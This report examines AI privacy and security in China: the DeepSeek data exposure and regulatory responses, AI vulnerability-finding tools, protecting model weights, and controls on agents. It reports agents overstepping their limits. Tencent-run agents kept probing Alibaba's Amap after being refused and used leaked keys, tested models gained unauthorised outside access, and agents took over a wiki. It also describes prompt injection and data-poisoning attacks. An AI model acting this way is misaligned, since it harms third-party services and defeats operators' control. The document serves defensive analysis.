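In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's systems. They listed about 30 of its public web addresses, most of which seemed harmless. They then checked for open ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections) other than the two that websites normally use. They found two, which led to a database with no password.

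Researchers at Wiz found DeepSeek's exposed database within minutes. They entered a simple command in a web browser and got a list of its contents. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from January 6, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, perhaps copied passwords and files from the server. Wiz did not test this because it limited itself to listing the database's contents.

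Wiz reported the problem to DeepSeek, which closed the database "promptly", though Wiz doesn't say how long that took. Wiz published its findings on January 29, according to Fortune (2025).

The database probably held only part of the app's traffic. Its million log entries average roughly 43,000 a day over the 23 days to January 29, which seems low for an app that had reached the top of the American App Store, and not every entry is a separate conversation. But if the database was open from January 6, anyone could have read the chats in it for about three weeks. The PIPL requires companies to control access to personal data and protect it, for instance with encryption. Leaving the database without a password failed to meet the most basic part of that requirement and let people get in without an advanced attack.

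### The Italian order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, what data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

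The authority rejected this because people in Italy could still use the website, and earlier users could still log in. On January 30 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the violations. DeepSeek had not answered the main questions, had published its privacy policy only in English and had not given a legal basis for each use of the data. It also had no representative in the EU, and the authority found that storing the data in China breached the GDPR's safeguards, particularly its security rules.

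DeepSeek had already disclosed in an earlier version of its policy that it stored the data in China. The Italian complaint was that the company had disclosed too little about everything else and had not protected the data as European law requires.

The order was hard to enforce because, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, Italian law requires internet providers to block sites for copyright infringement or illegal betting, but not for breaches of privacy. The authority therefore asked the communications regulator for help. The ban was still in force a year later, but a company with no office in Europe faced little risk from it.

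In June 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content because it unlawfully transferred users' data to China. Both companies declined to remove the app from their app stores, according to Christakis in *DeepSeek and the China data question*.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, also doubts the commissioner's legal argument. The GDPR's chapter on transfers applies when a company or contractor covered by the law passes data to someone else abroad. DeepSeek collects data directly from users, and under European regulators' own guidelines the chapter does not cover that. He argues that DeepSeek must still meet the GDPR's other requirements, including the duty to keep data secure. His objection seems right. Users face the same danger whichever chapter applies, but regulators would have a stronger case if they relied on the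 security duty, as Italy did.

### The South Korean findings

DeepSeek cooperated much more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. The company suspended new downloads in the country in February 2025, and the commission announced the first results of its investigation on April 24.

DeepSeek sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). One of the companies, a ByteDance-affiliated cloud provider called Beijing Volcano Engine, received everything users typed. About 1.5 million people may have been affected, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

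DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that the transfers helped improve security and the app's design. The commission answered that those improvements did not require users' full messages, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10. An engineer fixing a broken button needs to know which button a user pressed, but doesn't need the medical question they typed beforehand.

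The investigators also found that users could not opt out of having their data used for training and that DeepSeek did not check whether they were under 14. DeepSeek added an opt-out on March 17 and later introduced age checks. Its policy had also mentioned collecting the rhythm of users' typing. DeepSeek removed that clause, saying that it had never collected this data and had included the clause too early, while still designing the service.

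The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the messages it had sent to Volcano Engine and establish a legal basis for sending data abroad. The recommendations would become equivalent to a binding order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days. DeepSeek accepted them in part, and on April 28 it published a policy in Korean and resumed downloads, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

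Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, attribute the difference between Italy and South Korea partly to enforcement. The Korean commission had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, so DeepSeek had reason to take it seriously. But DeepSeek could also meet most of the Korean demands with a new policy, a new setting and one fewer data feed. It would have had to build or rent a separate service outside China to satisfy a regulator that objected to storage there.

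DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in late May 2025, after Greek regulators took action, and it now lets European users opt out of having their data used for training. As of January 2026, it still did not offer to store data in Europe and had not explained what access the Chinese authorities might have. In the policy it published in February 2026, it again names China as the place where it collects, processes and stores personal data.

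### Enforcement inside China

Chinese regulators also act against apps that collect too much data. In May 2025, a cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security publicly named 35 apps for breaking the rules on personal information, including two AI assistants. The centre found that Zhipu's Qingyan had collected more information than users authorised, and that Moonshot's Kimi had collected information not directly related to its functions.

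Regulators can also fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations of the PIPL. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) reports that Hainan province's internet regulator fined an internet company for neglecting its cybersecurity and data security duties, though the case did not specifically concern AI.

These cases are good evidence that the PIPL restrains companies, but they don't show that the state's own access to users' data is limited, since the centre that named Kimi belongs to the ministry that runs the police.

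### Foreign bans and the replies

Many governments have barred DeepSeek from official devices without banning it for the public. Christakis and Raj list Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic. In the United States, the Defense Department, NASA, the Energy Department, Congress and several states have restricted it.

The governments feared that Chinese intelligence services could obtain the data, that the software was insecure and that its answers followed the Communist Party's line. The first fear is the strongest reason to keep the app off officials' phones. A diplomat who asks a chatbot to improve a negotiating paper reveals the paper, and even a series of harmless questions can show what a ministry is planning. Neither the Italian order nor the reported Korean findings say that Chinese intelligence read anyone's conversations,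 so the bans rest on what Chinese law allows and on DeepSeek's poor security in early 2025. Those grounds are enough to ban the app from official devices, where employees can use something else, but they are a weaker reason to forbid it to private users such as students.

After the Korean findings, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing had never asked companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally and never would, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent*. This doesn't answer the main concern, because a request under the National Intelligence Law would be legal in China. Publishing how many requests AI companies receive and how many users they affect would be more useful.

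The restrictions did little to slow DeepSeek outside the West. Christakis and Raj report that its downloads rose 960% in the nine months after R1 appeared, citing Microsoft research that put its market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. The same research put its share in China at 89%, which is hard to reconcile with QuestMobile's more recent count, where Doubao has more than three times as many users. Christakis and Raj conclude that European regulators can't rely on market access as leverage over a company that treats the European market as optional.

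### Running the model locally

When people run DeepSeek's downloaded weights on their own computers, the company doesn't receive their messages. It therefore can't train on those messages or leave them in an open database, and Chinese authorities can't obtain them from the company.

Open-weight models keep users' data from the developer only if users control the computers the models run on. Many people reach these models through another company's app or cloud, and that company receives their messages instead of the developer. DeepSeek's policy doesn't cover apps that outside developers build on its platform, so users of those apps have to read the outside developers' terms. A hospital that runs the model itself must also secure it, and can leave its own logs open to the internet, as DeepSeek did.

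Downloading a model can itself be dangerous. Christakis reports that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights but did find altered versions that could run hidden code when loaded. A search for R1 on Hugging Face returned more than 1,000 derivative models. The official version also required users to turn on a setting that lets the downloaded files run their own code, so users had to trust whoever supplied them.

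A genuine copy of a model run locally can still leak data if someone gives it access to private information and a way to send it out, such as email or other tools. CAISI, the American testing centre, ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights in 2025 and planted malicious instructions in the material they were working on. R1-0528, the most resistant DeepSeek model it tested, tried to send users' login details to an attacker in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the leading American models in the test. The DeepSeek models tested are now old, so the figures may not apply to its current ones.

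## Defending models and company systems against attack

An intruder in an AI developer's network can read users' messages, and may also be able to copy unreleased models, use the company's computers or alter its training data. Developers have had less time to keep intruders out since April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

### What an attacker may want

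Unpublished weights are valuable and easy to carry. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights, like Moonshot's K2, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. A company that plans to publish its weights still has reason to protect them, because a thief could get the model before the safety tests are finished. The company may also have a more dangerous version that it never plans to publish. MiniMax, for example, restricted M4's abilities for the public, so a criminal would prefer the unrestricted weights.

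A second target is the computing cluster, the thousands of linked chips a company uses to train and run its models. An intruder could run their own programs there at the company's expense or interrupt a training run. Either would hurt a firm short of computing power, as Moonshot was in July 2026.

An attacker may also want to corrupt the company's products. They could add text to the training data that teaches a model a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Or they could tamper with software that the developer and thousands of other companies install. The American think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese AI systems can carry security weaknesses into foreign networks and give Chinese intelligence more to attack, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Criminals could use the same weaknesses, as could foreign spies targeting companies in China.

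### From inventory to repair

Defence starts with an inventory of every server, database, account and piece of software, because a company can't protect something it has forgotten about. An inventory should catch problems like DeepSeek's exposed database, and it also saves time when someone announces a flaw. For example, *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)*, from the South Korean security firm AhnLab, lists affected products including the web server NGINX, the storage program MinIO and the image tool ImageMagick. A developer with a good inventory can find its copies of these in minutes.

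The next step is to limit access. Many engineers need to use an unreleased model, but very few need to copy its weights, so the company can require two people to approve each copy. It can also limit the speed of outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could send out a terabyte in about 22 hours. At one megabit a second, it would take about 93 days, which gives the company much more time to notice the theft.

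Test environments need to be separate from everything else, including the internet. On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had given the models internet access, according to ChinaTechNews' *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026). A company can catch such a mistake by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before starting the model.

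Developers also depend on code and data from outside. They can test new software on an isolated machine, approve one version, and compare the digital fingerprint of every later copy with that of the approved version. A match proves only that the file hasn't changed since approval, so it doesn't help if the approved version was already corrupt. Training data is harder to check because nobody can read billions of documents. Developers can record where each batch came from, search for odd phrases that appear too often, and remove a batch if its source turns out to be bad.

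Monitoring should catch some attacks that get past these defences. Warning signs include an employee's account that suddenly reads weight files, a job on the cluster that nobody ordered, and a server that sends out far more data than usual. The company should keep its logs on a separate system, where an intruder can't delete them.

The last defence is to repair flaws before attackers use them, and AI has put this one under the most strain.

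### What Anthropic announced

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after this scheme, also promises up to $100 million in free use of the model.

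In its May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In open-source software alone, Mythos had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. One flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine.

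The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's public records. The main ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the company's dashboard listed 421. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws and so has an interest in showing that raw AI reports aren't enough, but anyone can check his comparison against the public ledger.

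With help from Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Of the five flaws that Mythos reported to the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one was a real vulnerability. The publicized totals of flaws found by Mythos are probably too high, but even half as many would overwhelm many repair teams.

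### Less time to react

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security firm 360, says that turning a valuable software flaw into an attack used to take months or years and may now take minutes or hours. He puts the average cost of finding one at under $1,000, according to 王 in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*. Zhou sells security products, so he benefits from alarm about attacks. But his figure is close to what Epoch AI paid for each working attack on Firefox, although those attacks started from published fixes.

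In May 2026, Google's threat researchers confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find an unknown flaw, build an attack on it and carry it out, according to Creative Collaboration's *AI finds 10,000 vulnerabilities. China is copying the models* (2026). The flaw let the criminal bypass two-factor authentication, the second check that many companies add to a password. On June 22, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)).

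The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, states that attackers exploit 28.3% of publicly listed flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. This figure probably covers only flaws that somebody did exploit, since attackers never use most listed flaws. Even so, a company that installs updates once a month will sometimes be too late.

### 360's answer to Mythos

On June 24, 2026, 360 unveiled two systems at a conference in Beijing. Tulongfeng looks for flaws in software, and Yitianzhen automates network defence. Zhou called Tulongfeng "China's version of Mythos" and said that China risked "one-way transparency" if only Americans could search software this way, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

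360 used a team of cooperating agents rather than training a new model as strong as Mythos. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20–30% behind in basic ability and said that the agents had made up for this. Some agents identify the parts of a program an attacker is most likely to target, and others follow data through the code. The system then writes an attack and tries it in a sandbox, so that in principle it reports only flaws it has confirmed (CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026)). Tencent's Atuin agents show that this approach can raise a model's score considerably.

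By 360's count, Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest may also be real, but the company's claim is the only public evidence for them. Reuters couldn't verify the claims. Zhou also said that Microsoft had acknowledged three old flaws the system found in Windows and Office.

An earlier claim by 360 gives some reason for caution. In the spring, the firm said a previous version of its technology had found nearly 1,000 flaws, including one in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft credits the kernel discovery to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, judged the earlier system significant but not equal to Mythos. He compared it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity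 Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*.

360 offers its tools first to members of an alliance whose name translates roughly as Rock Shield. CBINEWS names ten founding members, among them the chip designer Phytium, the operating-system maker Kylin and the database firm Dameng. None of the ten is a leading AI developer. Gartner, a research firm, pointed out in July that most companies in China were excluded from both the American scheme and 360's.

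### Other firms and universities

Less had been published by June about other Chinese responses. In May, the security company NSFOCUS released *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026), which suggests ways to defend networks and develop software. QiAnXin, another large security firm, joined a training alliance led by Xidian University, alongside Alibaba and Huawei. The alliance links eight universities with these companies and has opened a cyber range for practising attack and defence.

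A team at Xidian under Professor Shen Yulong also released XuanZhi, a model for cryptography research and fixing weaknesses in networks. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes XuanZhi's purpose but gives no test results. The article mentions QiAnXin and Alibaba only as members of the alliance, so it is not evidence that either had built a rival to Mythos.

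Chinese work on automated hacking is much older than Mythos. In 2017, a team from the military's National University of Defense Technology won the first of China's Robot Hacking Games, a series of contests for software that finds flaws by itself. By 2019, the military was running its own contests, according to CSET's *Robot Hacking Games*. This history makes it more plausible that 360 could build a capable system quickly, though it doesn't confirm the company's figures.

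Chinese law also requires companies and researchers to report software flaws to the government before publishing them. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, runs a national database of these flaws. 360 supplied it with at least 35 a year, according to research by Dakota Cary of Georgetown University cited in *Qihoo 360* (Antipov, 2026). Cary worries that the ministry delays publication of some flaws and that spies may use them in the meantime. If so, a tool like Tulongfeng could leave more flaws open for longer. This would also endanger Chinese developers, since they run much of the same software as others.

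### When reports outnumber repairs

Suppose an organisation can repair 200 serious flaws a month and AI tools report 1,000 a month as serious. If all 1,000 are serious, the backlog grows by 800 a month. If only 62.4% are, as in the sample of Mythos findings that people checked, it grows by 424.

| | All reports are serious | 62.4% are serious |
|---|---|---|
| New serious flaws per month | 1,000 | 624 |
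| Repairs per month | 200 | 200 |
| Backlog after one year | 9,600 | 5,088 |
| Time to clear it if reports then stop | 4 years | About 2 years |

The organisation also has to find out which reports are wrong. Checking 1,000 reports at two hours each would keep about twelve people busy full-time, and they may be the same people who would otherwise fix the flaws. Cloudflare, an internet company that tested Mythos, found that reports were easier to judge when they included a working demonstration of the flaw.

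If the organisation repaired flaws in the order they arrived, one reported at the end of the first year would wait up to four years. It does better to repair the worst 200 each month and leave most of the others for much later. It can identify the worst flaws by asking whether attackers are already using them, whether an outsider can reach them and what an attacker would gain. The four flaws below are invented examples.

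| Flaw | AI's rating | Can an outsider reach it? | Working attack? | What is at risk | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login page of the chatbot | High | Yes | Yes | Users' conversations | Repair first |
| Software that runs the training cluster | High | Only through a staff computer | Yes | Unpublished weights | Repair second |
| Image reader in the app | Critical | Yes | No | One isolated server | Repair third |
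| Abandoned test program | Critical | No | Yes | Nothing | Delete the program |

The AI's ratings would have put the last two flaws first. The second flaw should move to the top if the company suspects that an intruder has already reached a staff computer. When a repair will take weeks, the company can block access to the faulty program or turn off the feature that uses it. One repair to a shared library may remove dozens of entries from the list.

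Hiring more people would help, but the organisation would need five times its current repair capacity to keep up with 1,000 serious flaws a month. AI can do some of this work. Anthropic reported that companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source software is slower to repair because volunteers maintain much of it. Some of these volunteers asked Anthropic to send its flaw reports more slowly.

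A published fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with a Firefox fix. An organisation's backlog of unfixed flaws shows attackers where it is weak, so the backlog needs protection similar to that of unpublished weights.

### Official warnings about tools that run models

Someone who downloads a model also needs software to run it, and careless settings can undo the privacy of running it at home. If the software accepts connections from the internet without a password, strangers can use the owner's computing power and may be able to read their files. An old version of the software can be dangerous even with the right settings.

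In early 2026, Chinese authorities focused their warnings on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to a person's files, accounts and other software. On February 5, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned of known flaws, malicious plugins and web pages with hidden instructions that could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security issued its own warning about a week later, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

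OECD's *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China* (2026) records data breaches, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts in incidents involving OpenClaw and similar programs. 360 left OpenClaw out of its own office platform, and Zhou cited uncertain security and high running costs as the reasons.

Users can avoid many of these problems by installing updates, refusing outside connections they don't need and giving the program its own account with few permissions. Developers can help by making these the default settings, because many people never change the defaults.

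### How Chinese developers guard unpublished weights

Very little is publicly known about how Chinese developers protect unreleased model weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and ByteDance don't seem to have disclosed how many employees can copy an unreleased model, how they store it or whether outsiders have tried to steal it in a test. MiniMax strengthened its systems after testing M4, but that is a single case. The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter from May to October 2026 cover export controls, risk tests and limits on hacking ability, but not the theft of weights.

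Companies have a legitimate reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since a full description would help an attacker. They could still say whether an outside team had tested those defences. Filing doesn't supply the missing information either, because none of its pass marks measures how well a company protects its model weights.

American developers also keep many details private, but Anthropic has at least shown that protection can affect its schedule by delaying training of its next model, partly to guard it better against theft.

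ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, so it probably has more to lose from theft than DeepSeek, which usually has to keep a model's weights secret only until it publishes them. But if DeepSeek's new risk policy leads it to hold back a dangerous model, it will have to guard those weights for as long as they remain dangerous, which could be years.

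## Controlling agents that act on their own

An agent can do harm even when no one has broken into the network, by carrying out its task in a way nobody wanted. In October 2026, agents that Tencent was testing kept trying to get data from Alibaba's map app, Amap, after it had denied them access, and more than 150 apps barred ByteDance's phone agent from operating them.

### Why content filters are not enough

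According to 赵精武 (2026), in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, the official Chinese definition of an agent, from May 2026, includes the ability to act as well as to decide. A content filter checks what a user types and what the model answers, which is adequate for a system that only answers but not for one that also acts. If an agent deleted a year of contracts while tidying a mailbox and reported only that the mailbox was tidy, a content filter would not block the report.

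An agent usually works with its user's permissions. If someone lets it manage their email, the mail server receives the request from the same account whether the person or the agent deletes a message. The agent also acts on services that belong to other companies, which may never have agreed to deal with it.

An agent reads pages written by strangers, who may have planted hidden instructions in them. IBM calls this attack indirect prompt injection. The agent's model cannot reliably tell these instructions from its user's orders.

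极客网's *第一线DYXnet AI 安全方案* (2026) points out that an update can also let an agent's tool export or overwrite data when it could previously only look things up. The article promotes a security product, so it may be biased towards making filters look inadequate, but the argument is sound. In November 2026, a Chinese industrial research institute also included hidden instructions and unauthorised actions in its list of ten agent risks.

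### Six controls on one invoice

Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices as they arrive by email. One invoice is forged and contains hidden instructions for the agent to pay a criminal's account.

The company should first give the agent its own identity. If the agent logs in as the accountant, the bank's records will show that the accountant prepared the payment. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of China's industry ministry, warns that agents imitate people so closely that trust based on identity may stop working (赖 and 黄, 2026, *筑牢智能体发展安全防线*).

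The next control is to limit the agent's permissions to what it needs, which here means reading one mailbox and preparing payments to accounts the company has already approved. The forged invoice then fails even if the agent treats it as genuine. The company has to set these limits in the mail and banking systems, because hidden text that overrides the agent's instructions still can't give it new permissions there.

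A person should confirm some of an agent's actions, such as adding a new supplier. *“六要六不要”建议* (2026), a list of "six dos and six don'ts" from the industry ministry's vulnerability platform (NVDB), recommends a second confirmation before an agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. For a payment, the confirmation screen should show the supplier, amount and account number. Someone who approves 200 routine payments a day will soon stop reading them, so the company should save confirmations for unusual cases.

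Limits on web access keep the agent away from malicious pages and make it harder to send data out. The invoice agent may need only the mail system and the bank, but then it can't check online whether a new supplier exists.

The company also needs logs, which the agent can't edit, of what the agent read, which tools it used and what it sent. These logs help the accountant find the forged invoice and check whether the agent paid any others like it, though they don't stop the first bad payment.

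Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent by cutting off its access, without relying on it to obey. They must also cancel any payments it has scheduled. NVDB recommends an emergency cut-off for agents that trade on financial markets, because an out-of-control agent could keep placing orders. The agent pact that Chinese companies made in November 2026 also covers monitoring and cut-offs.

### Official warnings about open-source agents

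The authorities wrote much of this advice for the open-source agent OpenClaw. On March 10, 2026, the emergency team CNCERT warned that OpenClaw's weak default settings could let attackers take full control of a system, according to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026). Even without an attacker, the agent might misread a command and delete emails or important production data, according to *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (Global Times, 2026).

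On March 13, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that OpenClaw agents might ignore their users' instructions, delete data or take over devices. Nine days later, CNCERT and an industry association told individuals to install the program only on a separate device or in an isolated environment, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) describes both documents. Officials were stricter about factories, 环球网 reported. They warned that the agent could override an operator's legitimate commands and damage equipment, and said companies should in principle not give it system-level permissions.

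This is good advice, but much of it is hard for home users to follow. NVDB tells users to review an add-on's code before installing it, which most people can't do. An assistant without access to sensitive personal data can't do much of what people want from it. A company can build safe settings into its commercial agent for everyone, but nobody can do that for every copy of an open-source program, so officials have to address the users.

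Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, also warned about the same program in May, in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

On September 17, China's Ministry of State Security published a broader warning, prompted by an American case. It said agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages there, including test answers and ways around their restrictions. The ministry advised people to set firm permissions, be careful about granting web access, and stop an agent and keep the records if it oversteps, according to 央视新闻's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026). It also criticised OpenAI for not disclosing the incident sooner. On September 28, agents on Tencent's cloud began to misbehave in a milder way.

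### Tencent's agents and Alibaba's maps

Between September 28 and October 8, 2026, a large group of agents tried to answer everyday questions about places in China. One question was which entrance most Amap users choose when navigating to a certain zoo. Amap's bot defences blocked many of the agents, and some of them looked for other ways to get the data.

Swarmchasers, an independent group of AI safety researchers, noticed the activity in the public records of a website that scans links for threats, and published a full account (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026, *We found a Chinese fleet*). By October 5, the researchers had recorded 2,599 scans involving Amap and at least 35,300 requests to it (岳, 2026, *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图*). That is about 14 requests per scan, probably because loading one page takes many requests. Scans peaked at 1,810 in one day (Downing, 2026, *AI agent fleet likely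 from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data from rival*). The final count was 2,818 attempts.

According to 观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026), most of the agents' attempts to probe Amap failed or returned a login screen, an anti-bot page or nothing. But seven scan reports contained Amap access keys, and one set of keys returned real location data. Some of the keys came from public tutorials, and a company had leaked others in its published code. Another 57 reports showed attempts to reach Alibaba's development or pre-release systems, though the researchers couldn't tell whether those systems gave valid answers. The researchers found no evidence that the agents escaped Tencent's sandbox or entered Amap's internal systems.

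At least one agent obtained the entrance figures for Chengdu Zoo from a stored copy of a page, but the researchers couldn't determine whether it read the result or finished its task, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026).

The researchers also talked to the agents. After they published a preliminary report on October 4, a message in one of the agents' online inboxes suggested that agents had seen it. The researchers then added text that human readers couldn't see, offering to fetch data for any agent that asked. On October 7, an agent told them it was checking a public fact about a scenic spot for its operator. It said it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox but declined to give technical details "for security reasons".

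An agent's description of itself is weak evidence, since models often describe themselves incorrectly. Some of these agents called themselves Claude, but the researchers think they were probably mistaken. The conversation is much better evidence of a weakness, because the agents had accepted an invitation that strangers had hidden on a web page. Criminals could have used the same weakness to give the agents false data or harmful instructions.

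| Question | What the researchers observed | What they inferred | What Tencent said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents? | Tencent Cloud servers had created all 17 inboxes they could check, and some traffic carried a label matching a Tencent web address | The agents ran on infrastructure linked to Tencent's Hunyuan AI unit | The activity came from an evaluation of models |
| Which models were they? | Some agents called themselves Claude | The name was probably wrong | Third-party models, not Hunyuan |
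| What was the aim? | Repeated questions about the same places, with changing methods | Agents were answering specific questions, not copying the map in bulk | No evidence of deliberate targeting |
| Did they work together? | Many similar runs at the same time | They probably worked separately | No evidence of coordination |

The server addresses alone were weak evidence, because anyone can rent computers from Tencent Cloud, but the label was a stronger clue. Tencent confirmed the incident on October 16, when its Hunyuan unit stated on X that "some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior" (Amir, 2026). It promised tighter network access controls and better monitoring of agents. According to The Straits Times, this was apparently the first such incident that a major Chinese company had acknowledged. Alibaba declined to comment.

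Other details come from anonymous sources. A person close to Tencent told the researchers that the agents had been used in a temporary project, now over, run by a team separate from Hunyuan's developers. A person familiar with the matter told 岳 that the agents had behaved normally and had not tried to hack anything. The claim about hacking is defensible if hacking means breaking into a system, but looking up a zoo entrance with a key that another company had accidentally leaked is not normal behaviour.

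Tencent's denial that it deliberately targeted Amap is plausible but covers only intent. The test question asked what Amap's users do, which only Amap's data could answer, so whoever wrote it sent the agents to a rival's service. That person may still have expected the agents to give up when Amap refused. Outside developers had built the models, but Tencent ran the test and gave the models access to the web.

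### Which control would have helped

The agent that spoke to the researchers said its web traffic went through a proxy, a computer that relays traffic and can inspect it. If so, Tencent already had a place to enforce limits and keep records.

| Control | Effect on the Amap incident | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Amap could have complained to Tencent on the first day | Amap and other sites could block every labelled agent |
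| Narrow permissions | A ban on keys that Tencent had not issued would have prevented use of the leaked ones | Staff must keep a list of valid keys and check requests against it |
| Confirmation | A person could have ended the task when Amap first refused | Unattended tests would have to wait for an answer |
| Limits on web access | A list of approved sites would have prevented most of the detours | The agents could no longer browse freely, which was part of the test |
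| Logs | Staff could have noticed the rising number of refusals | Somebody, or a program, has to watch them |
| Way to stop | An automatic cut-off could have ended the incident early | Some harmless tests would also stop |

Limits on web access would have prevented the most. Tencent could have asked Alibaba for permission to use its data or to give the agents saved copies of the relevant pages. Saved copies take time to prepare and make a browsing test less realistic, but they also make it fairer because the correct answer can't change between models' attempts.

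An automatic cut-off would have been the simplest remedy. On the busiest day there were 1,810 attempts, or about 75 an hour. If nearly all of them failed, a cut-off set at 50 refusals would have ended Tencent's test in roughly 40 minutes. The other ten days averaged about 100 attempts each, and even at that pace the test would have ended within a day instead of running for 11. The 50-refusal threshold is hypothetical, but a much higher one would still have cut the incident short.

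Human confirmation works only if the company asks for it sparingly. At a minute each, approving all 2,818 attempts would have taken someone 47 hours. Asking once, after Amap's first refusal, would have been enough if the person knew what the agent proposed to do next.

Tencent has promised to tighten network access and monitoring, the two most obvious gaps. The researchers don't think the problem is unique to Tencent, and the known cases at American companies were worse. But agents kept running for four days after the preliminary report appeared online, and nobody has said publicly whether Tencent noticed them before then.

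### ByteDance's phone agent

ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant operates apps by recognising the buttons and text on the screen and imitating taps, swipes and typing, as 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* explains. An app's developer doesn't have to build anything for it. If a user asks for a cup of milk tea, the assistant will try to find a shop, choose the drink and fill in the order, leaving the user to confirm the payment.

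ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a preview of an AI assistant on the Nubia M153 phone on December 1, 2025. The next day, WeChat began logging out some people who had used the assistant in its app. WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security checks had probably reacted. Some users had trouble logging in to Taobao, and several banking apps displayed warnings. ByteDance switched off the WeChat function on December 3 and announced limits on the assistant's use for finance and games two days later. This timeline comes from *突发！豆包想操纵手机* (符, 2026), a commentary on a financial blog.

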